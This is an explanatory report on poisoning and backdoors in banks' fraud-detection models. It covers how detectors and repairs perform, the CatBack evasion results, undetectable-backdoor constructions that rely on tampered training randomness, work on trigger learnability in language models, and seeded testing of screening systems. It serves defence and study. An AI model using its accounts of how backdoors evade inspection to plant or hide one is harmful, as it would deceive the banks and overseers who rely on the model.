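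Supervisors are still working out what to ask for on data provenance. BIS's *In data we trust?* (2026), a paper on how they approach AI data in finance, finds that relying on outside providers increases concerns about data quality and security. According to a summary by the consultancy iason (2026), the paper calls for further supervisory guidance on subjects including data lineage, the record of where data came from and how it changed.

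## Can poisoned records or models be found by inspection, and repaired?

If a record's history does not show whether its label is right, a bank can look for traces of poisoning in the dataset as a whole or in the trained model. Cinà and colleagues count more than 70 defences against poisoning in image recognition alone. Most of the well-known ones examine the inside of a neural network, so many do not transfer directly to decision trees, which the banks in the ECB's workshops mainly used.

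### Finding poisoned records by what the model makes of them

Poisoned records that look ordinary in a table may still stand out inside the model, because the model has learned to treat them in a special way. The best-known method based on this idea is Spectral Signatures. It has four steps:

1. Train a neural network on the suspect data, run every training record through it, and save the activations of a late layer. These are the numbers that its neurons produce shortly before the final decision.
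2. Find the direction v in which the activations vary most.
3. Give each record i, with activations r<sub>i</sub>, the score s<sub>i</sub> = r<sub>i</sub> · v.
4. Remove the records with the most extreme scores and retrain.

Inspecting activations can reveal poisoned records only if the bank has the training data and the poisoned records form a separate group in the activations. De Gaspari and colleagues note that some attacks on image models produce such a group because they pull the poisoned images towards a chosen target inside the network. Other attacks work through the training steps instead and may leave no such group.

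The group must also be large or distinct enough to affect v. Suppose the activations of ordinary records have a standard deviation of σ in every direction. A group that makes up a share ε of the data, at a distance Δ from the rest, adds about ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance. To match the ordinary variance σ², a group of 2% needs to be about 7σ away. Forty records in a million would have to be 158σ away. If the bank ran the method only on the 440 records in the affected leaf of the decision-tree example, they would need to be only 3.5σ away. But the bank would have to search thousands of such subsets, and each search would turn up some unusual but harmless records.

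Decision trees have no layer of activations to examine. A bank could train a neural network on the same data just to inspect its activations, since the poisoned records are in the data whichever model the bank uses in practice. This would help only if the network learned the same exception as the trees, and nobody seems to have tested this approach on fraud data.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse examines the model and doesn't need the training data, so a bank could try it on a supplier's model. For each answer the model can give, it searches for the smallest change that pushes almost any input to that answer. A backdoor is a shortcut to the attacker's answer, so the change for that answer should be unusually small. If the change has size s, its score is

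|s − m| / (1.4826 × MAD),

where m is the median size across all answers and MAD is the median distance from m. A score above 2 suggests a backdoor.

The calculation doesn't work for a model with only two answers, such as "fraud" and "legitimate". The median of two sizes lies halfway between them, so both are one MAD from it and score 1/1.4826, or 0.67, however obvious the backdoor is.

Neural Cleanse also searches by following gradients, but a decision tree has no useful gradient because its output stays constant and then jumps. Trying out values one by one can be applied to any model, and Pleiter and colleagues did this with TabNet, a neural network for tables. They found that tables contain too many natural shortcuts. On the forest data, changing the elevation alone could make even a clean model predict one type of forest almost regardless of the other features. A poisoned model had a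 shortcut to a type the attacker had not chosen, as well as the one the attacker had planted. The search worked better when the trigger was a single unimportant feature, but a trigger made of several features was harder to find than the natural shortcuts.

A fraud model has natural shortcuts too. It will probably pass a one-euro payment to a payee the customer has used for ten years, regardless of the payment's other features.

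### Pruning neurons

Fine-Pruning is meant to remove a backdoor without identifying its trigger. The defender runs clean records through the network, deletes the neurons that respond least to them, and trains the remaining network on clean data. The method assumes that the backdoor relies on neurons that ordinary records hardly activate. Decision trees have no neurons to delete, and pruning their rarely used branches instead would also remove branches that detect rare frauds.

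Pleiter and colleagues tested pruning on FT-Transformer, another neural network for tables, with a one-feature trigger in the forest data. They had to delete half the output neurons in the layers they pruned. This cut the attack success rate from 99.7% to 1.7%, but accuracy fell from 95.4% to 70.2%. Further training on 20,000 clean records set aside for this purpose raised accuracy to 92.1%, while the attack success rate rose only to 4.2%.

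That is a good result, but the researchers knew the trigger, so they could tell when the backdoor was gone. The attack success rate did not begin to fall until they had deleted about 20% of the neurons, and by then accuracy was already falling. A bank that did not know the trigger would see only the loss of accuracy and might stop deleting neurons too early.

### CatBack

In *CatBack* (2025), Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, who also worked on the earlier study with Pleiter, gave these defences a harder test. Their attack changes categories, such as a person's occupation, as well as numbers. It calculates one change and adds it to each poisoned record's own values, so the records are not copies of each other. It also keeps the results close to common values.

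The attacker had full access to the training data and could relabel records. The five datasets each had between 11,162 and 11 million records and covered census incomes, bank marketing, forest cover, card fraud and particle physics. The four models were XGBoost, TabNet and the transformers FT-Transformer and SAINT. With 1% of the records poisoned, the attack success rate was above 90% in most tests, and accuracy on clean records hardly changed.

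XGBoost was no safer than the neural networks. The attacker could not design the trigger on XGBoost, so they designed it on TabNet and then trained XGBoost on the same poisoned data. The attack succeeded on 94% to 100% of records with the trigger. When the attacker had only a tenth of the data, the rate was still at least 83%. The attack also worked on models built by Google's automated machine-learning service, which gave no warning about the data.

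Tajalli and colleagues then tried to detect or remove the backdoor. They gave Spectral Signatures a considerable advantage by supplying the share of poisoned records and using the method to remove one and a half times that many. The attack still evaded it in over 78% of cases according to the paper's introduction, or more than 75% according to its results section. Poisoning was harder to detect at lower rates. However, the method found most of the poisoned records in the bank marketing data, the smallest dataset.

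Neural Cleanse detected none of the attacks, and neither did Beatrix, which looks for unusual correlations between a network's activations. But these failures are weaker evidence than they seem, because four of the five datasets have only two classes. On those datasets, 11 of the 12 published Neural Cleanse scores for poisoned models are within 0.02 of 0.67, the value the formula always gives when there are two classes. Beatrix reports the logarithm of its score, and 11 of its 12 results are about −0.394, the logarithm of the same number, so its last step probably has the same flaw.

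Only the forest data, with seven classes, was a fair test of either method. Neural Cleanse gave the three poisoned networks scores of 0.003, 1.52 and 0.005, all below the threshold of 2, so it flagged none of them. One clean network scored 1.91, higher than any of the poisoned ones. The method failed, but the evidence comes from one dataset.

For Fine-Pruning, Tajalli and colleagues deleted up to 90% of the neurons in the pruned layers and added a sixth dataset, of poker hands. The table shows how often the attack still succeeded after pruning. Its success rates before pruning were between 93% and 100%.

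| Dataset | FT-Transformer | SAINT |
|---|---|---|
| Census incomes | 25% | 84% |
| Bank marketing | 23% | 100% |
| Forest cover | 99% | 66% |
| Card fraud | 0.2% | 91% |
| Particle physics | 64% | 78% |
| Poker hands | 75% | 66% |

The paper reports that Fine-Pruning failed in more than 75% of cases. Its table shows nine failures in twelve cases, counting as successes the two in which the attack still worked about a quarter of the time. On the card data, Fine-Pruning removed the backdoor from one network but left it almost intact in the other. Both were 99.95% accurate on clean records, so a bank could not have told from accuracy which one still had the backdoor.

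The card-fraud results should be read with some caution because, in the published defence tests, the trigger made the model predict the rare class, fraud, which is the opposite of what a criminal wants. At a poisoning rate of 1%, that dataset also contains about five poisoned records for every fraud, far more than in the forty-record example.

Two common outlier detectors, which examine the data and so could be used with any model, did no better. Isolation Forest flagged 520 census records as outliers, but none of the 520 poisoned ones. DBSCAN flagged 56% of the clean census records but only 18% of the poisoned ones.

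### Why did Spectral Signatures work in the earlier study?

Pleiter and colleagues tested three defences and found Spectral Signatures the most successful. It separated poisoned from clean records in most of their tests, but the two groups overlapped on the physics data when the trigger used ordinary values.

The two studies differ mainly in how the attacker changed the data. In the first, the attacker gave every poisoned record the same few values, which made the records easy to group. In *CatBack*, the attacker optimised the change to work while disturbing the data little. The first study also tested an attacker who chose values typical of the class they wanted the model to predict, and Spectral Signatures mostly stopped working. On the forest data it could still separate the poisoned records, but some clean classes had similar-looking groups, so a defender might have removed clean records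 instead.

The earlier study also tested the method only on TabNet, while *CatBack* used several networks. The method is still worth trying when a bank has a suitable neural network, because some attackers are careless and a clear group of odd records would be a useful lead. But the absence of such a group is only weak evidence that the data is clean.

### Searching from known examples

A bank that has found some poisoned records, perhaps after a police inquiry, can search for others like them. Han, Atefi and colleagues developed a method that does this for images and needs very few examples (*SAGE*, October 2026).

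They first train a neural network on a separate set of images, so that it gives similar activations to images with the same label. An expert then verifies a small number of images from the suspect data. In the main tests this meant 22 images, two clean ones from each of ten classes and two poisoned ones. For every other image i, the method calculates

p<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> w<sub>ij</sub> g<sub>j</sub> / Σ<sub>j</sub> w<sub>ij</sub>.

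Here g<sub>j</sub> is 1 if verified image j is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and the weight w<sub>ij</sub> grows with the similarity between i and j. The result is a weighted share of poisoned examples, and the method removes image i if this share is at least 0.5. The method does not train a model on the 22 examples, which would be too few to learn from reliably.

On the CIFAR-10 dataset, the method was tested against attacks on a single chosen image. In each test, it found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average. These attacks succeeded in 15% to 100% of trials before the method was applied and in at most 5% after. On a second dataset, it found only about half the poisoned images, but this still reduced the attack success rate from 30% to 10%. It was less effective against four backdoor attacks, which worked on 90% to 94% of images with the trigger before the method was applied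 and on 13% to 46% after.

When Han and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, about a third to half of the images it removed were clean, which amounted to up to 1% of all clean images. At the same rate, a bank would discard up to 10,000 clean records in a million to find forty poisoned ones. It could spare 10,000 legitimate transfers, but not 10,000 confirmed frauds. The method also removed several times as many clean images when its clean examples were picked at random instead of two from each class.

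It is not obvious how a bank would apply this to transactions. The image network could learn from a public dataset because photographs have much in common, but each bank computes its own features. For a tree model, a simpler measure of similarity might be the share of trees in which two records land in the same leaf. In the forty-record example, this measure would find the other 39 poisoned records from a single known one. The match would be less exact with many trees. Han and colleagues did not test tabular data or tree models.

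Verification is also different in a bank, where an investigator would have to learn why someone sent a genuine payment to classify it as poisoned. Han and colleagues also assume that the experts make no mistakes and that the known poisoned examples resemble the unknown ones. An attacker could make the poisoned records more varied, though this would make them somewhat less effective, and they have not yet tested their method against such an attacker.

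### Training on separate parts and taking a vote

The voting defence in the previous section does not have to identify any poisoned records. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) showed that the defence can guarantee some decisions will stay the same despite a limited number of changes to the training data.

A hash function assigns every record to one of k parts, one for each of the models that vote. One inserted or removed record affects only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If the winning answer has n<sub>1</sub> votes and the other has n<sub>2</sub>, then m insertions or removals cannot change the result as long as

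2m < n<sub>1</sub> − n<sub>2</sub>.

The factor of two is there because each changed vote takes one vote from the winner and gives it to the loser. Suppose 51 models vote 45 to 6 that a transfer is fraud. After 19 changed votes, the result would be 26 to 25 and the transfer would still be flagged. After 20, it would be 25 to 26 and the transfer would pass. Inserting or removing up to 19 records therefore cannot hide this fraud, but 40 could.

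Altering a record counts as removing one and inserting another, because the new version may belong to a different part. The guarantee therefore covers only nine altered records. If the bank keeps each account's records in one part, forty records from eight accounts could directly change at most eight votes.

The forty records would probably do much less harm than this worst case. Spread over 51 parts, they average fewer than one per part, and a tree with a reasonable minimum leaf size would not learn an exception from one or two records. The guarantee is reliable but pessimistic because it doesn't depend on any such assumption about how the models learn.

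The method suits decision trees because it works with any training algorithm that always gives the same model for the same data. But frauds are again in short supply, with only about 39 for each of the 51 models. A kind of fraud with ten known examples would be missing from at least 41 of the parts, and the vote might never flag it even without an attack. A bank could raise an alert when as few as five models vote for fraud, and then forty changes could not hide the transfer with 45 votes. But any honest payment that five weak models flagged would also raise an alert.

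In Levine and Feizi's tests on images, the guarantee depended heavily on the task. They could guarantee at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted images for handwritten digits, but against only nine for the harder CIFAR-10 photographs.

The guarantee also covers backdoors, but only if the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes. The guarantee does not cover evasion. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each record in several models according to a fixed scheme. There may not be much more to gain, since *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that both methods are within a constant factor of the best possible protection, if its conjecture is true and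 the models learn from as little data as possible.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that inspection has a limit when someone else trains the model. In the paper's example, a bank hires a dishonest firm to train a model that approves loans. The model does well on the bank's test data, but the firm can get any application approved by changing it very slightly, and it sells this service to applicants.

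"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives two kinds of construction. The first can add a backdoor to any model, including a decision tree. It uses a digital signature scheme, so only someone with the secret key can produce an input that activates the backdoor. A bank that can only submit inputs and see the answers cannot feasibly find even one input on which the model differs from a clean one. The proof of this does not cover a bank that can read the model's code, so such a bank has a better chance of finding the backdoor.

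The second kind stays hidden even from a bank that has the complete model and its training data. The dishonest firm uses the correct algorithm and honest data, but tampers with the random numbers that start the training. To tell the resulting model from a clean one, the bank would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. This proof covers certain simple neural networks that consist partly of random numbers, but it doesn't cover gradient boosting.

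"Undetectable" here means that no efficient test works, that is, no test whose running time grows at a manageable rate with the size of the model. The result depends on standard but unproven assumptions in cryptography. If they hold, better inspection tools will not solve the problem for the models covered by the proofs. A later result by Bogdanov and colleagues, mentioned in the section on validation, extends the concern to deep networks.

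An attacker who can only add training records cannot use these constructions, because they require control of the random numbers or the finished model. Goldwasser and colleagues think backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably be detectable, citing Spectral Signatures as a reason. *CatBack* shows experimentally that detection can be difficult in practice, which is a much weaker result than a proof that every efficient method must fail.

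*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) supports this distinction. If training on labeled examples can teach a model to recognise a trigger, a defender can run the same training on similar examples, using no more than the attacker did, and get a model that recognises it too. An attacker cannot plant a trigger through the labels if it is too complicated to learn from examples. In experiments on four language models, attack success and the defender's reconstruction rose together when the secret behind the trigger was simple, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

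The argument applies when the attacker can pass on the trigger only through the labels. It also assumes that the defender already has examples sorted by whether they activate the backdoor. A bank looking for an unknown blind spot has no such examples, and Kaneko does not claim that detecting a backdoor is easy. The result is more useful after an investigation has uncovered a batch of missed frauds, because the bank can then try to learn what they have in common.

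Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a bank using an outside supplier could provide the random numbers for training itself and demand a mathematical proof that the supplier followed the agreed procedure. Producing the proof takes considerably more computing than the training. The approach also works only if the bank already knows which training procedure it wants, and banks often hire a supplier because they don't know which one to use.

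### Retraining without the poison

If the bank has identified every poisoned record, the safest repair is to delete them and retrain the model from scratch. In the forty-record example, this restores the original tree, which flags the pattern.

Deleting most of the poisoned records may not be enough. The pattern has only three frauds and one genuine legitimate record, so a tree that can form very small leaves might still pass it with two poisoned records left. The bank would then have to find 39 of the 40. With a minimum leaf size of 20, finding 25 would be enough, because the remaining 15 and the four original records would be too few for a separate leaf. They would fall into a larger leaf that would still raise an alert.

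When the bank cannot identify the poisoned records, it can retrain from a snapshot of the data saved before the attack. This removes undetected poison but loses everything the bank has since learned about fraud. The bank can add back newer confirmed frauds after checking them, and leave out newer "legitimate" records from suspect sources. Choosing the snapshot date is difficult. If an insider has been dismissing alerts for two years, last year's snapshot is already corrupt, and frauds that the bank has always missed will be labelled legitimate in every snapshot.

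A neural network also has to start from weights that predate the attack.

### Adjusting the existing model

Fine-tuning on clean data takes less computation than retraining from scratch, but it is less reliable. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that their signature-based backdoors can survive it. Tajalli and colleagues tried complete retraining after changing a quarter of the features in a quarter of the training records, to imitate a change in customers' behaviour. The attack success rate fell to 19% and 24% for TabNet on two datasets, but stayed at 99% and 92% for SAINT. They suggest that scheduled retraining might remove triggers over time, but because the results differed so much between the two models, a bank would need to test its own model before relying on it.

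Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of particular records without a full retraining. Exact unlearning produces the model that the bank would have got without those records. This is easier if the bank already uses the voting defence, because it only has to retrain the models trained on parts of the data that contained the records. Forty records assigned at random would fall in about 28 of 51 parts.

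Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights instead. One simple version reverses the usual direction of training for the unwanted records:

θ′ = θ + η∇L<sub>u</sub>(θ),

where L<sub>u</sub> is the loss on those records, ∇L<sub>u</sub> is its gradient, and η is the step size. The model becomes worse at reproducing their labels. But it could stop passing the forty payments themselves and still pass new frauds with the same pattern, because the calculation measures only the forty. It also needs the same complete list of poisoned records as a full retraining does. A bank should therefore test the adjusted model on new examples of the pattern and compare it with one trained from scratch. For gradient boosting there is usually little reason to take this shortcut, since retraining is fairly quick.

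A bank has fewer ways to repair a model from a supplier. Without the training data, it cannot delete poisoned records or go back to a snapshot, and fine-tuning may not be enough. If the bank has good reason to distrust the supplier, it should replace the model with one that someone else trained on different data.

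## How can a model be tested for blind spots on specific patterns?

A bank can test a model without seeing its training data or looking inside it. It sends the model artificial examples of known crimes, called seeded test cases, and counts how many raise an alert. Ordinary validation data contains too few real frauds of any rare pattern, and its labels may be wrong. Testers can make as many seeded cases of one pattern as they need, and they know the right answer for each.

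### Making the test cases

The bank starts with a list of criminal patterns, which it can take from its own past investigations and from official typologies (descriptions of known criminal methods that police and supervisors publish). Typical entries include splitting cash into deposits below a reporting threshold and sending money around a circle of accounts until it returns to its owner.

Testers then make many versions of each pattern. Paladini and colleagues, for example, distinguish two ways of stealing from an online bank account. A criminal can log in from their own device with stolen credentials, or use malware on the customer's device to redirect a payment the customer is making. If every test case involved an unfamiliar device, the bank would not learn whether the model catches the second kind of theft. Testers should also vary the amounts, the timing, the age of the account and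 the type of payee.

It is safer to invent payments and let the bank's software calculate the model's input features than to edit those features directly. Many features are calculated from a customer's earlier payments, and Paladini and colleagues warn that editing them directly can produce values that no possible sequence of payments would give. With invented payments, a test case that involves a two-year-old account needs two years of invented history.

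Test cases should go through the whole system, from the first record of a payment to the analyst's decision. At NatWest, for example, software recorded cash as cheques. A test deposit that started at a cash centre would have exposed the error, but the monitoring rules might have worked perfectly on a deposit already marked as cash.

If analysts don't know which alerts are tests, the bank can also measure how often they dismiss real crimes. Suppose the model flags 57 of 60 test cases and analysts escalate 45 of those. The model's recall is 95%, but the whole system's is 75%. The bank should report both figures for each pattern.

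### Keeping the cases secret

Test cases must stay out of the training data, because a model trained on them may recognise them without being any better at catching real crimes. The risk is worse if the bank runs the cases in its live system. If the model misses one, label feedback can mark it as legitimate, and the bank would poison its own model by retraining on it. To prevent this, the bank needs a separate list of the test cases so it can remove them before each retraining.

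The people who label data should not see this list. A corrupt analyst who knew which alerts were tests could handle those correctly and dismiss the real ones. An insider who knew which patterns were tested could also plant a blind spot for an untested one. A small team that neither labels data nor trains models should therefore write the test cases and replace them regularly.

The same approach works for a language model that searches documents. Testers can invent a customer, write a few articles that link the customer to a crime, and ask the system for a risk assessment. They can then add harmless articles about the same customer and check whether the system still reports the crime. They should use a separate copy of the grounding data, since a false article left in the original could affect later answers.

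### How many cases are enough?

Suppose a model misses a share p of all variants of a pattern. The chance that it catches every one of n independent test cases is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. To find the largest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup> ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the model catches all 60 cases, the bank can say with 95% confidence that it misses less than about 5% of such cases. The table shows this upper limit for other numbers of cases, and how much the limit rises if the model misses one.

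| Test cases | Upper limit if the model misses none | Upper limit if it misses one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 30 | 10% | 15% |
| 60 | 5% | 8% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.6% |

These limits apply only to variants like the ones tested. They also assume the cases are independent, but sixty slight variations on six originals are not independent. If the model treats all ten versions of each original alike, the bank has in effect tested six cases, and the upper limit is 39%.

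Testing many patterns makes it more likely that the model passes on one of them by luck. If a model misses slightly more than 5% of the variants of each of twenty patterns, there is about a 60% chance that it catches all 60 test cases for at least one pattern. To be 95% confident about all twenty at once, the bank would need 117 cases of each.

In practice, few models would get perfect scores. The tree in the forty-record example catches 90% of all frauds, so it should miss about six of 60 typical cases. A few scattered misses mean little, but a complete blind spot is easy to recognise once testers try the right pattern. If the model caught 90% of frauds with that pattern, it would have only a one in a thousand chance of missing three in a row. Three test cases could therefore be enough to justify an investigation, as long as they contain the trigger pattern.

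The hard part is choosing the right test cases. If the trigger pattern appears in only 1% of the variants that testers might write, a set of 60 cases has a 55% chance of not including it.

### Why can't a bank test every combination?

Suppose a model uses 30 features and testers divide each into ten bins. There are 435 ways to choose two features and 100 combinations of bins for each pair, which gives 43,500 pairs of values. For three features, the number is

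(30 × 29 × 28 / 6) × 10³ = 4,060,000.

Testing the three-feature combinations alone, at 60 cases each, would take about 244 million cases. A trigger pattern could also use four features, and there are 274 million four-feature combinations.

Each record has a value for every feature, so testers can cover 4,060 triples with a single record. About 15,000 random records would include almost every triple, and a computer can score them quickly. But a low score for one of these records would be little evidence of a blind spot, because a record with random values may not look like fraud. Many of the records would also be impossible, such as one for an account that is one day old but has made payments for two years.

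A test can also miss the trigger if the bins are too wide. If the real trigger covers only a tenth of the right bin for each of three features, just one in a thousand records with the right combination of bins would activate it. Narrower bins would solve this but multiply the number of combinations to test.

A bank therefore has to choose which combinations to test. It makes sense to start with those that a criminal could produce with real payments and would profit from. Provenance records can narrow the choice further by identifying combinations where most of the "legitimate" labels came from one source or no analyst checked them.

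### Comparing models trained on different data

A bank can also train two or more models on data from different periods or sources and look for transactions on which they disagree. In the forty-record example, a tree trained before the forty records arrived would flag the rare pattern, while the current tree would pass it. The bank does not need to know which transactions are fraudulent to make this comparison, so it can use recent payments that nobody has investigated.

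Suppose two models each flag 5,000 of a million transfers, and 4,500 transfers are flagged by both. The models disagree on 1,000. If those 1,000 include ten hidden frauds, analysts will find one for every hundred transfers they review, compared with one in 100,000 for a random sample of all transfers. These figures are invented, and models trained on very different data may disagree much more often. Grouping the disagreements by shared features would help, because a blind spot should produce a cluster of similar cases.

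The method works only if at least one model flags the pattern, so comparing models trained on different periods fails when both datasets contain the poison. Leaving out one source's records may still work in that case, but, like the source filter, it is weak against poison that came from several sources.

New kinds of honest business will also cause disagreements, since an older model wasn't trained on them, so an analyst still has to decide which model is right. A bank that uses the voting defence already has a set of models trained on separate data and could examine the transactions on which they disagree.

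### Changing known frauds

Testers can also start with a real fraud that the model catches, change a few of its features, and watch for a sudden fall in the score. In the forty-record example, a fraud in the affected leaf scores 75%. If testers give it the rare pattern and keep it otherwise similar, the score falls to 6.8%.

Changing one feature at a time would not find a pattern that consists of three values. With 30 features, each divided into ten bins, there are almost three million ways to change three features of a single fraud. A computer could score them all, but many would be impossible payments.

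A drop in the score can also have a legitimate explanation, such as a natural shortcut based on a long-standing payee. Testers can filter out many of these cases by testing the same change on a second model trained on other data. If the score drops sharply in one model but barely moves in the other, the combination deserves a closer look.

The results of the search depend on which frauds the testers start with. A change may hide a theft from an emptied account but not a laundering payment that has other suspicious features, so the bank should start with several frauds of each type it cares about.

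### Cases the model did not find

The bank can also estimate recall separately by replaying cases from police requests, court cases, complaints and reports from other banks through the current model and counting how many it flags. Suppose the police ask about 40 customers in a year, and the model had flagged only 12 of them before the request. That implies a recall of 30%, even if recall measured on the bank's own labels is higher.

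This estimate has its own bias because the police do not choose cases at random. Some investigations may have started with a report from the bank itself. The bank should exclude those because its model had already caught the customer. The remaining cases may still be mostly the crimes that the police find easiest to investigate.

One discovered case can lead to others. The FCA's *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026) describes a bank whose monitoring system flagged a repeat payment, which turned out to involve controlled goods bound for Russia. The bank searched its past transactions and found a similar payment that had passed screening because a logistics company in a third country hid the destination. It then added that company to its internal sanctions list.

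Testers should also base new seeded tests on a case like this. They can vary the company, the country and the amounts to find out whether the system missed one payment or a whole class of them.

### Reviewing transactions that raised no alert

A random review of unflagged transactions can uncover crimes that nobody thought to look for because, unlike the other methods, it does not depend on a suspicion, a disagreement or a discovery. It also produces labels that do not depend on the model's earlier decisions.

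The problem is the amount of work. At the example bank in the first section, ten frauds with the hidden pattern are among 995,000 unflagged transfers, or about one in 100,000. The chance of finding at least one in n random reviews is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)<sup>n</sup>,

which reaches 95% at about 300,000 reviews. At ten minutes each, that would take about thirty analysts a year. They would find around 27 ordinary missed frauds as well as three with the hidden pattern, and would have to notice that those three had something in common. If analysts recognised only half of the frauds they reviewed, they would need twice as many reviews.

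The bank can review fewer transfers by concentrating on suspicious groups. If the ten frauds are in a group of 2,000 similar transfers, reviewing a random 500 of them gives a 94% chance of finding at least one. The bank could choose such groups using model disagreements, police cases or combinations with many unchecked labels.

Reviewing some groups more heavily than others distorts the totals, but the bank can correct for this. If it reviews a quarter of a group, it counts each fraud it finds there as four. If it found three frauds in the 500 reviews, it would estimate about twelve in the group.

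A small random sample of the other unflagged transfers is still worthwhile, although finding no fraud in it proves little. Suppose the bank reviews 993 of these 993,000 transfers and finds no fraud. By the same 3/n rule, up to 0.3% of the 993,000 could still be fraudulent, or about 3,000 transfers. Repeating the sample every month would slowly narrow this range.

For money laundering, reviewing accounts is usually better than reviewing single payments, because one transfer may look ordinary by itself. Reviewers should not see the model's score, because it might lead them to assume that a customer is harmless.

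### Supervisors' tests of sanctions screening

Seeded testing is already common in sanctions screening, where the right answers are public. A tester takes names from an official list, changes the spelling of some, and checks which ones the system recognises. The results show how much a system can miss even when no one has attacked it, but they are weak evidence about poisoned models because many of these systems match names by fixed rules.

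Sweden's financial supervisor, Finansinspektionen, gave 19 banks the same 5,000 names from United Nations and EU sanctions lists (*In-depth analysis of banks’ systems for sanctions screening*, 2024). The table shows the share of names that the banks' 21 customer-screening systems found.

| | Names as listed | Altered names |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 86.3% | 63.9% |
| Median | 99.3% | 73.4% |
| Average, weighted by number of customer relationships | 91.9% | 74.2% |
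| Average for four banks using the same system | 55.5% | 27.8% |

When the spelling matched the list, at least half of the systems found almost every name, though none found them all. Results varied much more on altered names, from 5.0% to 96.1%. A bank that tested only exact names could have thought its system was excellent even if it did poorly on altered ones.

The four banks with the worst results objected that their system could screen only registered customers, and that the test file did not separate first names from last names, as registration required. If they are right, the test caused part of their failure. But Finansinspektionen found differences between banks that used the same system, which suggests each bank's settings matter too.

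Finding more names can also mean more alerts to review. The systems raised an average of 4.0 alerts for each exact name they found and 7.1 for each altered one, and one system raised almost 50. The supervisor also tested 200 people and firms that were not on any list to count the false alerts. A bank should include such cases in its own seeded tests, because a model that flagged everything would have perfect recall.

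Finland's supervisor, FIN-FSA (2026), ran a similar test with 17 banks and payment firms. Most did well with exact names, but when letters or birth dates were changed, only seven did well in customer screening and five in transaction screening. Firms that had outsourced system maintenance did worse with both exact and altered names, but outsourcing may not be the cause, because those firms may have differed in other ways.

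The Finnish results also show why a bank should measure recall separately for each pattern. Eight firms detected names on Finland's national asset-freezing list poorly or not at all. The test included only nine names from that list, so even missing all of them had little effect on a firm's overall result.

In Britain, the FCA's *Sanctions systems and controls* (2023) covered more than 90 firms, many of which the FCA had tested with a tool it built. Some systems raised no alert for certain names on the UK list, and some firms could not explain why. By 2026 the FCA had assessed more than 150 firms. It reports that 90% of alerts in tests with exact names identified the right party, compared with 75% for slightly different names. These percentages cover only names that raised an alert, so they do not measure how many the systems missed, and they are not comparable with the Swedish figures.

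The FCA's list of causes is more useful because each one created a blind spot for a specific kind of name. Some systems excluded one-word names or names with digits by default. Others failed on names that exceeded a character limit, sometimes without any alert. Honorific titles could lower a match score until it fell below the alert threshold. In several cases, only the supplier could explain what had happened. Testing with seeded cases revealed these blind spots without anyone inspecting the software.

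Real matches would rarely have exposed these faults. In returns for 2024–25, about 95% of the firms that screened customers had found no true match among them since 2022. Such a firm cannot tell from its own results whether it has no sanctioned customers or its system fails to recognise them.

The Swedish and Finnish tests were run in test environments, so they could miss faults elsewhere in the live system. The FCA describes one bank where a failed data feed kept a set of transactions from reaching the screening system for an extended period. Routine monitoring did not detect the failure. A seeded payment entered in the source system would have revealed it, but a test of the screening software alone would not.

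### Testing on simulated laundering

Money laundering is harder to simulate than a misspelled name, because a tester has to invent accounts, relationships and a plausible history. *Synthetic Data and Anti-Money Laundering* (Gosland, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset that the FCA built with the Alan Turing Institute and two firms. The team took anonymised data from real bank accounts, added laundering patterns defined by experts, and generated artificial customers and transactions with similar statistics. They varied each pattern so that a simple fixed rule would not find every case. Some cases were easy to find with standard detection methods, and others were hard.

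The method creates each transaction independently, so it does not easily reproduce behaviour that depends on a sequence over time, as much laundering does. The team tried to compensate by embedding patterns in accounts selected from the generated data. Some customers in the data still had unusually many accounts, and some branch and currency details were inconsistent.

Gosland and colleagues could not always tell whether an odd pattern came from the added laundering, the privacy protection, or the interaction between the two. In seeded testing, a model may learn to recognise such an artefact instead of the crime, and would then score well in the test but fail on real cases. A bank can check for this by generating honest customers in the same way as the criminal ones. If the model flags the honest customers too, it is probably reacting to how the testers made the data.

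The dataset also contains only known patterns, and Gosland and colleagues warn that firms might tune their systems to those patterns without getting better at detecting anything else. The FCA offered the data to firms for a testing event in 2026, but it does not seem to have published the results yet.

*Project Hertha*, a joint project of the Bank for International Settlements Innovation Hub and the Bank of England, measured detection on a larger simulation, with 1.8 million accounts at eight artificial banks and 308 million transactions over one year. Experts helped design 2,000 laundering schemes based on ten patterns, such as collecting money from many accounts into one or moving it in a circle. About 1% of accounts and 0.04% of transactions in the training data were criminal.

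The project compared banks, which see everything about their own customers, with a payment system, which sees limited details of payments between all the banks. The researchers trained XGBoost models on nine months of data and tested them on the other three months. The training data included examples of seven patterns but left out the remaining three. Each model flagged the 1% of accounts it rated riskiest. The table shows the share of criminal accounts that each approach found.

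| | Seven patterns in the training data | Three patterns left out | All patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks alone | 52% | 33% | 44% |
| Payment system alone | 48% | 31% | 39% |
| Banks using the payment system's risk scores | 57% | 41% | 49% |

The models still found about a third of the accounts involved in the three patterns missing from their training data. The lack of examples may not explain the whole fall from 52% to 33%, because those patterns may have been harder to detect anyway. The project's report does not compare the same patterns with and without training examples. Poisoned data could also harm detection more than missing data does.

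The overall figures hid large differences between patterns. Average precision (the area under the precision-recall curve) was close to zero for some patterns and around 90% for others.

Project Hertha also tested whether a model trained without labeled examples could find laundering by searching for unusual accounts. With the payment system's data, this model found only 5% of the accounts in the three unfamiliar patterns, while the model trained on other kinds of laundering found 31%. A bank should not expect a general search for anomalies to replace tests of specific patterns.

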